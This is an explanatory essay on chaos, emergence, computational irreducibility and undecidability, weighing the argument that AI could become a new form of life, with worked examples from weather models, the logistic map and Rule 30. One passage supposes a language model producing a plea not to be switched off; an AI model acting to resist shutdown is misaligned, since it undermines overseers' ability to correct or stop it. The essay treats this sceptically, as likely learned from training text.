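# Unpredictability of complex systems and whether artificial systems could become a new form of life

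## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Complex systems, such as the weather, an economy or an ant colony, consist of many interacting parts, and their collective behaviour is hard to derive from those parts. During the twentieth century mathematicians and physicists showed that some of these systems resist prediction even by someone who knows every rule they follow. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind present AI systems, also consist of a great many interacting parts, and the engineers who train them regularly run into behaviour they had not planned. Some scientists and technology executives go further and say that AI could become, or already is, a new form of life. One line of reasoning ties these ideas together:

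1. Complex systems behave in ways that nobody can foresee from a knowledge of their parts.
2. Trained neural networks are complex systems.
3. The properties of living things could be among the behaviours that nobody foresees.
4. So a new form of life could arise in artificial systems without anyone designing it.

In the claim that artificial systems could become a new form of life, "could" means only that nothing anyone knows rules it out. Being unable to predict what a complex system will do leaves that possibility open but doesn't make it likely. To show that it is likely, the argument would need something more, such as a process that pushes artificial systems towards life-like properties. Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?* considers a similar argument about intelligence. The article admits that the idea resembles throwing spare parts into a box and hoping for a bicycle, then asks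 whether intelligence could still emerge from the right sort of very complex system. It answers "Perhaps", which is about as strong an answer as this kind of reasoning can support.

Some people who call AI a form of life are making a different argument, in which humans design the new life. The physicist Stephen Hawking predicted in an interview with Wired that "someone will design AI that improves and replicates itself", and called the result a new form of life (World Economic Forum, 2017). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also had designed systems in mind when he gave a warning in September 2026, reported under headlines such as Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026). According to Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a 'New Silicon Species', Says Mustafa Suleyman*, he was talking about what happens if companies keep developing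 systems that can set their own objectives, earn money and own assets. He was not claiming that today's chatbots are alive.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, comes closer to the undesigned version in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), where he describes AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He uses "creature" figuratively, but the four steps rely on the same contrast between being a creature and being predictable. William Haseltine, a former Harvard Medical School professor, makes the boldest claim in *A New Form Of Life* (2026). He holds that AI already counts as alive by any working definition drawn from biology, and that its emergence follows inevitably from the laws of the universe. Whether AI counts as alive depends on the definition of life, which is contested. Unpredictability alone cannot show that its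 emergence was inevitable, which is a much stronger claim than that artificial systems could become a form of life.

### Determined, predictable, understood

Discussions of unpredictable AI tend to conflate three properties, though a system can have some of them without the others. A system is deterministic if its rules and present state together fix its next state. A system is predictable in practice if someone can work out what it will do accurately and early enough for the answer to be useful. People understand a system if they can explain why it behaves as it does.

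Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from long records without any theory of gravity, so prediction does not require much understanding. Nor does understanding guarantee prediction, since a physicist can explain every bounce of a tumbling die and still be unable to predict the number it lands on. Prediction is even possible without determinism. No known rule fixes when a given atom of radium will decay, but we can predict with great confidence that half of a visible lump will have decayed in about 1,600 years.

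People most often confuse determinism with predictability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace linked the two in 1814, when he imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every particle, and that was vast enough to analyse the data. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain for it. His conclusion depends on those conditions, and no real forecaster has perfect data or unlimited computing power.

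The general name for something that has a state, and a rule that gives the next state from the present one, is a dynamical system. A cup of coffee will do as an example. Its state is a single number, the temperature T, and to a fair approximation it loses a fixed fraction of its excess over room temperature every minute. If the fraction is a tenth and the room is at 20 °C, the rule is:

T(next minute) = T − 0.1 × (T − 20)

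Coffee that starts at 80 °C is at 74 °C after one minute, 68.6 °C after two and 63.7 °C after three. This system is determined, predictable and understood. Measurement errors also shrink over time. If the thermometer was off by 2 degrees at the start, the forecast is off by 1.8 degrees after a minute and by only 0.2 degrees after 22 minutes. In other systems, the error grows. The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which tiny errors grow or shrink. A system is chaotic if tiny errors grow exponentially, within a bounded range, until the forecast is unrelated to the outcome.

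### Complex systems and emergence

Describing the state of the atmosphere takes astronomically many numbers, rather than the one needed for the coffee. In another article from the World Economic Forum (2017), a researcher who had studied the bots that edit Wikipedia gives the usual reasons why weather and markets are hard to forecast. Their parts interact in non-linear ways (doubling a cause does not simply double its effect), small changes can have large effects, feedback loops can run out of control, and nobody knows the exact state of the system at any one time. The article concludes that such systems are "intrinsically unpredictable", and applies this conclusion to groups of AI bots. The conclusion is a little too broad. We can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next July. A claim that a complex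 system is unpredictable should therefore specify what can't be predicted, since its averages may be easy to forecast even when its exact state is not.

Emergence is the idea that wholes have properties their parts lack. Its best-known modern statement is *More Is Different* (1972), by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who has those laws can therefore start from them and reconstruct the world. His opening example is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip. Through a quantum effect called tunnelling, the nitrogen passes through the base to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar pyramid twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier again, and nobody had observed it flipping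 at any measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never turns into its mirror image, and every sugar molecule that a living organism makes spirals the same way. The same laws govern all these molecules and, for these purposes, treat left and right alike, but a fixed handedness appears only as the molecules get bigger.

Anderson's other example, superconductivity, is the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. He wrote that physicists already knew all the fundamental laws they needed to explain it, but took another 30 years to do so.

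Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence, and how much the four-step argument leaves unexplained depends on which form it uses. In strong emergence, the whole has a power over its parts that does not come from the parts' own interactions. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Mark Bedau calls this logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic", and complains that its defenders keep citing the same two authors from decades earlier as evidence of its use in science. He instead proposes weak emergence, in which a large-scale state of a system can be derived from the rule for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, which means running the rule step by step.

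The coffee fails this test because the formula 20 + 60 × 0.9ⁿ gives its temperature after n minutes directly, so minute 1,000 takes no more work than minute 3. Bedau's example of a system that passes is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three living neighbours. One pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, grows irregularly, throwing off debris and small travelling shapes called gliders. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows forever except to run it. When run, it settles down after 1,103 steps, all of them determined by the same simple rule.

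Patterns like this are a standard subject in artificial life, the study of life-like processes in software, machines or laboratory chemistry. The computer scientist Christopher Langton launched it as a field with a workshop at Los Alamos in 1987. Its researchers try to learn how organisms work by building things that share some of their properties.

Some philosophers object that Bedau's definition describes only what people can know, not the world itself. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes this objection to Jessica Wilson. Bedau tried to answer it in advance by arguing that even a calculator of the kind Laplace imagined would have to simulate the system, only faster, so the limit has nothing to do with human weakness. The four-step argument works on either view, because in both cases nobody sees the outcome before running the system. It also doesn't require strong emergence, because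 if something life-like appeared in a computer program, the program's own steps would have produced it. Nor does it strictly require chaos, since Bedau holds that weak emergence is rampant in all complex systems, including those without any sensitivity to small errors.

Scientists have no single accepted definition of emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses one that is in tension with Bedau's. Under this definition, a system shows emergence when a new, shorter description of it still predicts what it does. For example, an engineer can describe a flowing liquid by its bulk properties without following individual molecules, and can build a bridge without quantum mechanics. Emergence in this sense makes a system easier to predict, at least at the coarse level, and surprise is not part of the definition.

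AI researchers often use "emergence" differently, to mean that an ability appears abruptly as models get larger or that nobody trained for it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) traces this usage to Anderson. Krakauer and colleagues reply that the survey, like most of the literature on language models, leaves out the shorter description that made Anderson's idea powerful. So a claim that AI shows "emergent behaviour" may mean that the behaviour surprised the AI's makers or that a compact theory describes it. The four-step argument requires Bedau's sense, in which the only way to find out what a system will do is to run it.

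### Training, weights and generation

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer, which has its own weights. Large models have billions of weights. These are random at the start of training, so the output is useless.

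Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce a measure of error, the loss. For a language model the raw material is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose a passage reads "the cat sat on the mat", and the network, given the first five words, assigns "mat" a probability of 10%. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. Calculus then shows how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The collection of all these slopes is the gradient, and the training program moves every weight a little way downhill:

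new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineers choose. After the step, the network might give "mat" a probability of 12%, for a loss of 2.12. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text, usually averaging over many passages at each step. Developers then typically train the model further, again through small changes to the weights, using examples of good answers and rewards for replies that people or automatic checks rate highly.

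After training, the weights stay fixed and the model can generate text. It takes the user's prompt as input and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A 500-token reply therefore takes 500 rounds, each using the output of the earlier rounds.

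Training a language model and generating text with it are both dynamical systems. In training, the state is the full set of weights, and the rule is the update formula together with the next batch of data. In generation, the state is the text so far, and the rule is the network plus the random draw of the next token. Either process could be chaotic without the other being chaotic.

The engineers have real but indirect control over all this. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares their work to growing a plant. The grower chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant will go but not the shape of each branch. Similarly, developers choose the basic architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, while the mechanisms inside the model form during training. Clark used the same image in a talk that The Decoder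 reported, calling the technology "more akin to something grown than something made". *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, makes the same point: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

OpenAI's study also provides an example of a mechanism that nobody wrote. The researchers trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which left few enough connections to trace. In the Python language, text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind. The researchers found a tiny circuit that records which mark opened the text, carries that information forward, and predicts the matching mark at the end. The circuit still worked when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they cut the circuit's few connections.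 No engineer had programmed this method, but people could understand it completely afterwards. Large parts of even these small models remain unexplained, and the models in commercial use are far bigger and more tangled.

However, language models are trained to close quotation marks correctly. Krakauer and colleagues contrast this with a quartz crystal, which produces a voltage when squeezed. That property comes from how the atoms interact, without design, selection or learning. A language model gets its abilities from training, which tunes each weight individually and extracts structure from a vast body of text. The researchers see no obvious "free" structure in such models like that in crystals. This makes it harder than it looks to judge whether unforeseen behaviour is evidence of life. If a language model produces something life-like, such as a plea not to be switched off, it may have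 picked that up from training text written by living people, in which case the network's complexity would explain very little.

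## How does chaos limit prediction?

Errors in a forecast of the coffee's temperature shrink because every cup ends up at room temperature, however hot it starts. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré came across the opposite behaviour in the late 1880s, while studying how three bodies, such as the Sun, the Earth and the Moon, move under one another's gravity. Newton's laws determine every such orbit, but Poincaré found some so tangled that he did not try to draw them. In a 1908 book he wrote more generally that a tiny difference at the start can become an enormous one later, making prediction impossible.

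Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran into the same problem in 1961. To re-examine part of a weather simulation, he restarted the program with numbers from an earlier printout. The printout gave three decimal places, but the computer had used six. The new run followed the old one for a while, then drifted away until the two no longer resembled each other.

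Lorenz (1963) showed in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* that if a system stays within bounds but never repeats itself, small differences in its state will ordinarily grow. A system that stays within bounds sooner or later comes back very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow its old path again and keep repeating it. The weather stays within bounds and doesn't repeat, so small differences in the weather must grow. However, Lorenz (1982) pointed out that forecasters can't tell from the lack of repetition how soon the uncertainty will become large. For that, they need to know the rate of growth.

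### The prediction horizon

While an error is small, it grows on average according to this formula:

error(t) = error(0) × exp(λt)

Here t is time and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Strictly, λ is the long-run average exponential growth rate of an error that stays much smaller than the system. For the coffee, λ is ln 0.9, or about −0.105 per minute. In a chaotic system, λ is positive.

Suppose a forecaster can live with errors up to a certain size, the tolerance. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when the error reaches that size:

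tolerance = error(0) × exp(λT)

Dividing by error(0) and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / error(0))

Better measurements always extend the forecast horizon, but only logarithmically. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds (ln 10)/λ to the horizon. The next tenfold improvement is usually much harder to achieve but adds only the same amount again.

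The logistic map, which biologists have used as a crude model of animal populations, shows how fast this happens. Its state is a single number x between 0 and 1, and its rule is:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

One run starts at 0.300 and another at 0.301. After three steps they are still close, at 0.994 and 0.996, but after eight steps they are at 0.448 and 0.719.

We can find the exponent λ by writing x as sin²θ. The rule then turns x into sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it, which makes λ equal to ln 2 per step. The error in x itself doubles only on average. In the example, the gap barely changed over the first three steps and then grew about 220-fold over the next five. In *Ein internes Vorhersagbarkeitsexperiment im Lorenz-Modell*, Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, Fraedrich and Smith (1995) similarly point out that the average doubling time in a model of Lorenz's needn't be typical,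 because some starting states are much easier to forecast from than others.

Now suppose we know the starting value to one part in 10 billion and can tolerate an error of 0.1:

T = ln(0.1 / 10⁻¹⁰) / ln 2 ≈ 30 steps

An instrument 1,000 times more precise would extend the forecast to about 40 steps. To forecast 1,000 steps ahead, we would need to know the starting value to about 300 decimal places.

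Prediction fails here because the forecaster knows too few digits of the starting state, not because the calculation takes too much computing power. The sine formula gives the state after 1,000 steps directly, if we multiply the starting angle by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The R pentomino in the Game of Life has no such shortcut, so Bedau could only run it and watch.

### A game of pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) applies the same reasoning to a physical object, a pinball table, as an example of a limit that would apply to any intelligence. The table is flat and frictionless, with three identical, perfectly circular disks arranged in a triangle. The ball loses no energy when it bounces, and the player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

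Consider two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance d apart. They meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions, so the ball would bounce off at slightly different angles. For a disk of radius R, the two outgoing paths differ by an angle of at least 2d/R. The next disk is at least a distance L away, and by then the paths are at least 2L/R × d apart. Heninger takes R as 2 cm and L as 5 cm, so the gap grows at least fivefold with each bounce:

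gap after N bounces ≥ 5ᴺ × initial gap

If two paths start 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, roughly the width of an atom, they are 2.4 cm apart after 12 bounces. This is more than a disk's radius, so a ball on one path could hit the centre of a disk while a ball on the other missed it. With a more realistic launcher, accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the player can plan about three bounces.

Most of Heninger's assumptions make his ball easier to predict than a real one. He ignores any error in its initial velocity, the slope of the table and the bumpers that kick the ball away. The weak point is his claim that nobody could, even in principle, place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. He bases this on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which an object's velocity becomes less certain as its position becomes more certain. But the effect is smaller for heavier objects. For an 80-gram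 steel ball moving at about a metre per second, the principle alone would allow an uncertainty of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. (In practice, the motion of atoms in the surfaces of the ball and disks would prevent such precision.) Even so, because the error grows about fivefold with each bounce, ten million times more precision would let the player predict only about ten more bounces.

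### Is there a two-week limit on weather forecasts?

Under the horizon formula, long forecasts require very small starting errors, but there is no final limit, because a small enough error always extends the forecast by another day. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) argued that some fluids are less predictable than this, and that no observer could distinguish them from nondeterministic systems even though they are formally deterministic.

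His argument depends on the atmosphere having structures of every size, from gusts to storms thousands of kilometres across. Errors in small structures double faster than errors in large ones, and they spread upwards to the larger structures. Suppose that perfect knowledge of everything bigger than 1,000 km gives us five days of useful forecasts (the figure is only for illustration). Extending that knowledge down to 500 km helps, but errors at this smaller scale grow faster, so we gain only about three more days. Going down to 250 km gains about two. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the scale adds 0.63 times as much as the one before, and the total never gets past:

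5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

The sum stays finite only if small structures have enough energy. If energy falls off steeply enough towards small scales, each halving adds as much prediction time as the last, and there is no limit to how far ahead we can predict. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results that assume the energy distribution of the standard theory.

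Theory alone doesn't give the number of days ahead that the real atmosphere can be predicted, as Lorenz (1975) acknowledged. Researchers estimate it by running a weather model several times from almost identical states and watching the runs diverge. In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig did this with ICON, a German weather model that solves the equations of physics. They began with differences between the starting states as large as the uncertainty in present-day measurements, then reduced them in stages to a thousandth of that size.

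At first ICON followed the horizon formula. Each time the initial differences between runs were cut by a given factor, the horizon grew by the same amount, until the differences were about a tenth of today's uncertainty. Further cuts added less and less time, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much error one tolerates, and all the runs began from the same date in June 2021, but the levelling off is what Lorenz's argument predicts. The results also suggest that forecasters could gain several days by reducing today's uncertainty.

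### Hindcasts to 33 days

The most direct challenge to the two-week limit is *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026). The study used GraphCast, a neural network trained to predict the weather on records from 1979 to 2015. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and computes its state six hours from now. For longer forecasts, it takes its own output as input, much as a language model does with tokens.

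Vonich and Hakim wanted to know how good GraphCast's predictions could be if it started from the best possible description of the atmosphere. So they made hindcasts, which are forecasts of weather that has already happened. They began with the usual estimate of the atmosphere's state on a given day in 2020, ran GraphCast forward, and compared the result with the weather that followed. Then they adjusted the starting state to reduce the error and repeated this many times:

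new starting state = old starting state − η × gradient of the forecast error

This is the same procedure that trains a neural network, except that it adjusts the starting state instead of the weights. The researchers applied it to 732 starting times and cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by 77% in the worst case. In a smaller set of 61 cases, which they tuned against 32 days of weather, the hindcasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and kept some statistically significant skill to day 33. The longer runs needed arithmetic with about twice as many digits because longer hindcasts require finer adjustments to the starting state.

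However, a hindcast of this kind isn't a forecast, because finding the right starting state for 1 March required data on the weather throughout March. We can do something similar with the logistic map. From a record of 30 steps, we can work backwards to the starting value with an accuracy of around one part in a billion, and a new run from that value will reproduce the record. But we got the extra digits from the record. Nobody could have measured them in advance, and they don't help us predict step 60.

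A fairer test of forecasting is how the hindcasts did after their tuning data ended. In the 32-day set, significant skill ended one day after that data did. The hindcasts tuned on 14 days of weather stayed better than ordinary forecasts until about day 30, or about 16 days after their tuning data ended. This is roughly consistent with the two-week limit.

Vonich and Hakim say the existence of their starting states is evidence about the atmosphere, but they don't claim to have a forecasting method. If small-scale errors ruined any forecast within two weeks, they argue, no starting state should allow a model to follow the real weather for a month. They also point out that the starting state has only 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it reproduces. This makes it harder to dismiss the result as memorisation, but doesn't rule that out, because weather maps six hours apart are very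 similar.

Alternatively, the tuned starting states may cancel out GraphCast's own errors rather than describe the atmosphere more accurately. To check, the researchers ran a different neural network, Pangu-Weather, from the same states. If the states were simply closer to the truth, both models should have improved about equally. Four days in, GraphCast's error had fallen by 62% and Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. The comparison is a little unfair to Pangu-Weather, which uses only one of the two starting snapshots, but a good part of the improvement is evidently specific to GraphCast.

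In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then kept the ordinary starting state and instead made small corrections to GraphCast's weights, separately for each of 36 dates. This cut the ten-day error about as much as tuning the starting state had. So we can't tell from a good fit to the known weather whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

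To separate the two, they then tuned both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Under this rule, GraphCast's gain from the new starting states alone dropped from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. The starting states that passed the test are probably closer to the truth, although the test could have missed errors that both models share. The researchers now write that they are less sure whether their 30-day hindcasts are evidence for a longer limit, because they can't say where a meaningful fit ends and overfitting begins.

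### Why coarse models may miss the problem

The 33-day figure also calls for caution because the version of GraphCast in these experiments is too coarse to represent the small, fast structures on which Lorenz's argument depends. Its grid points are about 100 km apart, too far apart to capture thunderstorms. The model is still chaotic, with errors that double about once a day, but it lacks the much faster growth of very small errors that is supposed to impose the two-week limit. Experiments with it therefore can't show much about whether that faster growth matters.

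Selz and Craig found the same gap in other AI weather models. When they shrank the starting differences, the forecast horizon in several of these models kept getting longer, as if the atmosphere's predictability had no limit. A few models did show a limit, but rounding errors in the computer chips caused it. In two of them, this numerical noise vanished when the researchers switched to a different kind of processor.

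Newer AI weather models produce a set of possible forecasts rather than one. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of them and found that errors spread to larger scales over five days, but that the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. The clearest example is NeuralGCM-ENS, whose forecasts at a scale of about 400 km started with less than a tenth of the spread of a physics-based system and never caught up. The other three started with about as much spread as the physics-based system at that scale, so their spread had little room to grow.

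Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the problem to the training data, which leave out small structures and fast changes. They tested this on Lorenz's toy model of the atmosphere, which has 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on occasional snapshots of the slow variables had a Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors grow, about eight times too small. Networks trained on everything reproduced the rapid error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The researchers attribute this to networks trained on coarse data learning the average effect of the small structures without reproducing their fast-growing errors.

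Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. The version that moves forward a day at a time gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no rapid growth of tiny errors. The version that moves an hour at a time showed something like this growth, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. Part of this loss may simply be because the hourly version's errors are fed back in as input 24 times as often.

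Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors may affect the large-scale weather only weakly, in which case the error growth missing from the AI models matters little. Durran and Gingrich (2014) offer some independent support for part of this. They studied forecasts of two winter storms and concluded that errors in the large-scale weather, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest scales, may often limit regional forecasts. Nobody has yet shown how to make a skilful forecast of day-to-day weather a month ahead, and the theoretical limit remains in dispute, though all sides agree that the atmosphere is chaotic.

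### What chaos leaves predictable

The logistic map has dependable averages, just as the weather in Paris does. The two runs that started at 0.300 and 0.301 soon have nothing to do with each other, but in the long run they almost certainly share the same statistics. Each spends about 20% of its time below 0.1 and only about 6% in the equally wide band between 0.45 and 0.55, and each averages 0.5. Mathematicians can derive these figures from the rule, with no knowledge of the starting value beyond the fact that it isn't one of a few special cases. (A run that starts at exactly 0.75, for example, stays there forever.)

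The set of states that a system settles into is its attractor. The attractor of a cooling cup of coffee is a single point, room temperature. Lorenz's three equations from 1963 have an attractor shaped like a butterfly's wings. We can't predict for long which wing the system will be on, but we can be sure it will stay on the attractor.

The argument that artificial systems could become a new form of life starts from the claim that complex systems behave in ways nobody can foresee. Chaos supports this claim for exact sequences of events, but gives much less support to the idea that a system will start doing something of an entirely new kind. The logistic map will never produce a number above 1, however long it runs, and a chaotic atmosphere continues to produce weather. If unforeseen kinds of behaviour do appear in complex systems, sensitivity to small errors is not enough to explain them.

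Climate scientists rely on the same distinction. A weather forecast starts from today's atmosphere and becomes less useful as errors grow. A climate projection estimates how averages and frequencies will shift when outside conditions change, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Meteorologists call these predictability of the first and second kind. The logistic map allows predictions of the second kind too. If we replace the 4 in its rule with 3.9, we still can't say where a run will be after 100 steps, but we know that it will never again rise above 0.975.

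Predicting how a chaotic system's statistics will change requires knowing how the system responds to new conditions, which records of its past behaviour may not show. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI models trained on coarse climate simulations can closely reproduce the simulations' key statistics, even though such data leave out the growth of small-scale errors. They also warn that simple data-driven models that omit some variables have failed to reproduce a system's response to external changes.

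## Can a system be unpredictable even when its state is known exactly?

Anyone who knew the exact starting value of the logistic map could use the sine formula to calculate its value at any later step directly. Other systems seem to have no such formula. Even when their starting state is a short row of ones and zeros that can be recorded exactly, the only known way to find out what they will do is to run them. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, contrasts this with chaos. Chaos theory showed that prediction requires the complete starting state as well as the rules. Wolfram argues that even with both, prediction may still take an enormous amount of computing.

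### Rule 30

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all change at the same time, each following the same rule about its neighbours. The Game of Life is a two-dimensional one. The simplest kind has a single row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of the cells to its left and right. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules, which he numbered from 0 to 255.

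Under Rule 30, a cell looks at its right-hand side first. If the cell or its right neighbour is black, its next colour is the opposite of its left neighbour's. If both are white, its next colour is the same as its left neighbour's. Starting from a single black cell, the first few rows are easy to work out by hand:

```
step 0          1
step 1        1 1 1
step 2      1 1 0 0 1
step 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
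step 4  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle cell was black in step 1, so in step 2 it takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour. That neighbour was also black, so the middle cell becomes white. The middle column of the pattern begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. This sequence looks random enough that Wolfram's company used Rule 30 for many years to generate random numbers.

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least about n steps of work. In the first billion steps, the column doesn't repeat and 500,025,038 cells are black, but this proves nothing about what happens later. For example, Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose middle column looks random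 for about 250 steps and then keeps one colour for at least a million steps.

The questions were still open in September 2026, when Condrey (2026) proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that no column can settle permanently on one colour if the pattern starts with a finite number of black cells. He could not rule out a column that eventually alternates between black and white.

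A closely related automaton shows what a shortcut would look like. If p, q and r are the colours of the left, middle and right cells, we can write two of the rules as arithmetic, keeping only the remainder after division by 2:

Rule 30: next q = p + q + r + qr

Rule 150: next q = p + q + r

Without the product qr, the pattern becomes regular. To find the color of the nth cell in the column next to the middle, we write n in binary and count the zeros at the end. The cell is black if that count is odd. One million in binary has 20 digits and ends in six zeros, so the millionth cell is white. In Rule 30, the obvious way to find the color of the millionth cell in the middle column is to run the automaton, which takes on the order of a trillion cell updates.

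A machine with four states could apply the Rule 150 formula while reading the digits of n from last to first. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) proves that a machine of this type for the middle column of Rule 30, if one exists, would need at least 8,191 states. This rules out only very small machines of one type, so it falls far short of ruling out every shortcut.

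### What is proved about irreducibility?

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome in far fewer steps than running it takes. He reasoned that to predict a system faster than it runs, a forecaster needs a computation more sophisticated than the system's own. But some systems are universal computers, which can carry out any computation given a suitable starting state. No forecaster's computer can be more sophisticated than that, so no general shortcut can predict these systems.

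Mathematicians have proved that some automata are universal, including the Game of Life and Rule 110, one of the 256 simplest. The claim that irreducibility is common in nature is a conjecture. Wolfram's 1985 paper only "suggests" it for physical systems, and he "expects" it of most chaotic ones. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is universal or irreducible, though Wolfram strongly suspects that it is both. He found no regularity in its middle column using statistical tests and neural networks, but a shortcut could still exist.

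Universality guarantees that some starting states make the automaton carry out a long computation, but a particular run, such as the one from a single black cell, may still have a shortcut. Proofs that a given calculation must take a long time are rare, and Wolfram acknowledges that most of the known ones show little more than that reading the input takes time.

### Questions that no program can answer

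The firmest results are about what a system will do if it runs forever. They go back to 1936, when the British mathematician Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, and the usual proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose someone has written a program H that takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always gives the right answer: "stops" or "runs forever".
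2. We can then write another program, D, that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop if it were given its own text as input. If the answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H's answer is "stops", D loops forever. If H's answer is "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong in both cases.
4. So H cannot exist.

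We have the complete text of D, so measurement error plays no part in this. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, generalises the result to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide for every program whether it has such a property. However, both results are about methods that work for every program. Many programs obviously stop, and engineers do prove that particular pieces of safety-critical software behave as intended.

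The Game of Life is a universal automaton, which means it can run any program, so the halting problem applies to it. No method can decide whether any given starting pattern will eventually die out. Bedau could find out what happens to the R pentomino by running it only because it happened to settle down. If another pattern were still growing after a trillion steps, we might never learn whether it would eventually stop.

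Wolfram includes self-replication among the outcomes that are undecidable in this way. Undecidability supports the argument about new forms of life better than chaos does, because no general method can predict which patterns in a universal automaton will start doing something of a different kind, such as copying themselves. This doesn't mean that many patterns will do so.

In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990), the physicist Cristopher Moore extended undecidability to moving objects by showing that a single particle moving in three dimensions can act as a universal computer, with the digits of its position serving as memory. The logistic map illustrates how this can work. If we write its angle as a binary fraction of a full turn, doubling the angle moves every digit one place to the left, much as a computer steps along a tape. Even someone who knew the particle's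 starting state exactly would have no general method for deciding whether it will ever reach a given place.

But the particle needs unlimited precision to store unlimited memory. In a real object, the jostling of atoms that limits Heninger's pinball player would scramble all but the first dozen or so digits. Wolfram himself assumes in his argument that physical systems hold only a finite amount of information in a given space, which rules out a computer like Moore's.

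### Finite systems and finite times

Undecidability disappears if the system is finite. A ring of n cells has only 2ⁿ possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one, and from then on it repeats itself. We can learn its whole future by running it until that happens.

Running a finite system until it repeats may take far too long. For the rings that Wolfram tested, the time Rule 30 takes to repeat grows roughly as 2 to the power 0.63n, where n is the number of cells. If that holds for larger rings, 100 cells would take about 9 billion billion steps, or nearly 300 years at a billion steps a second, and 200 cells would take longer than any computer could run. A fast general method for predicting universal automata of limited size is also unlikely to exist. Predicting their eventual behavior is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory,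 and most computer scientists believe, without proof, that some of those problems have no fast solution.

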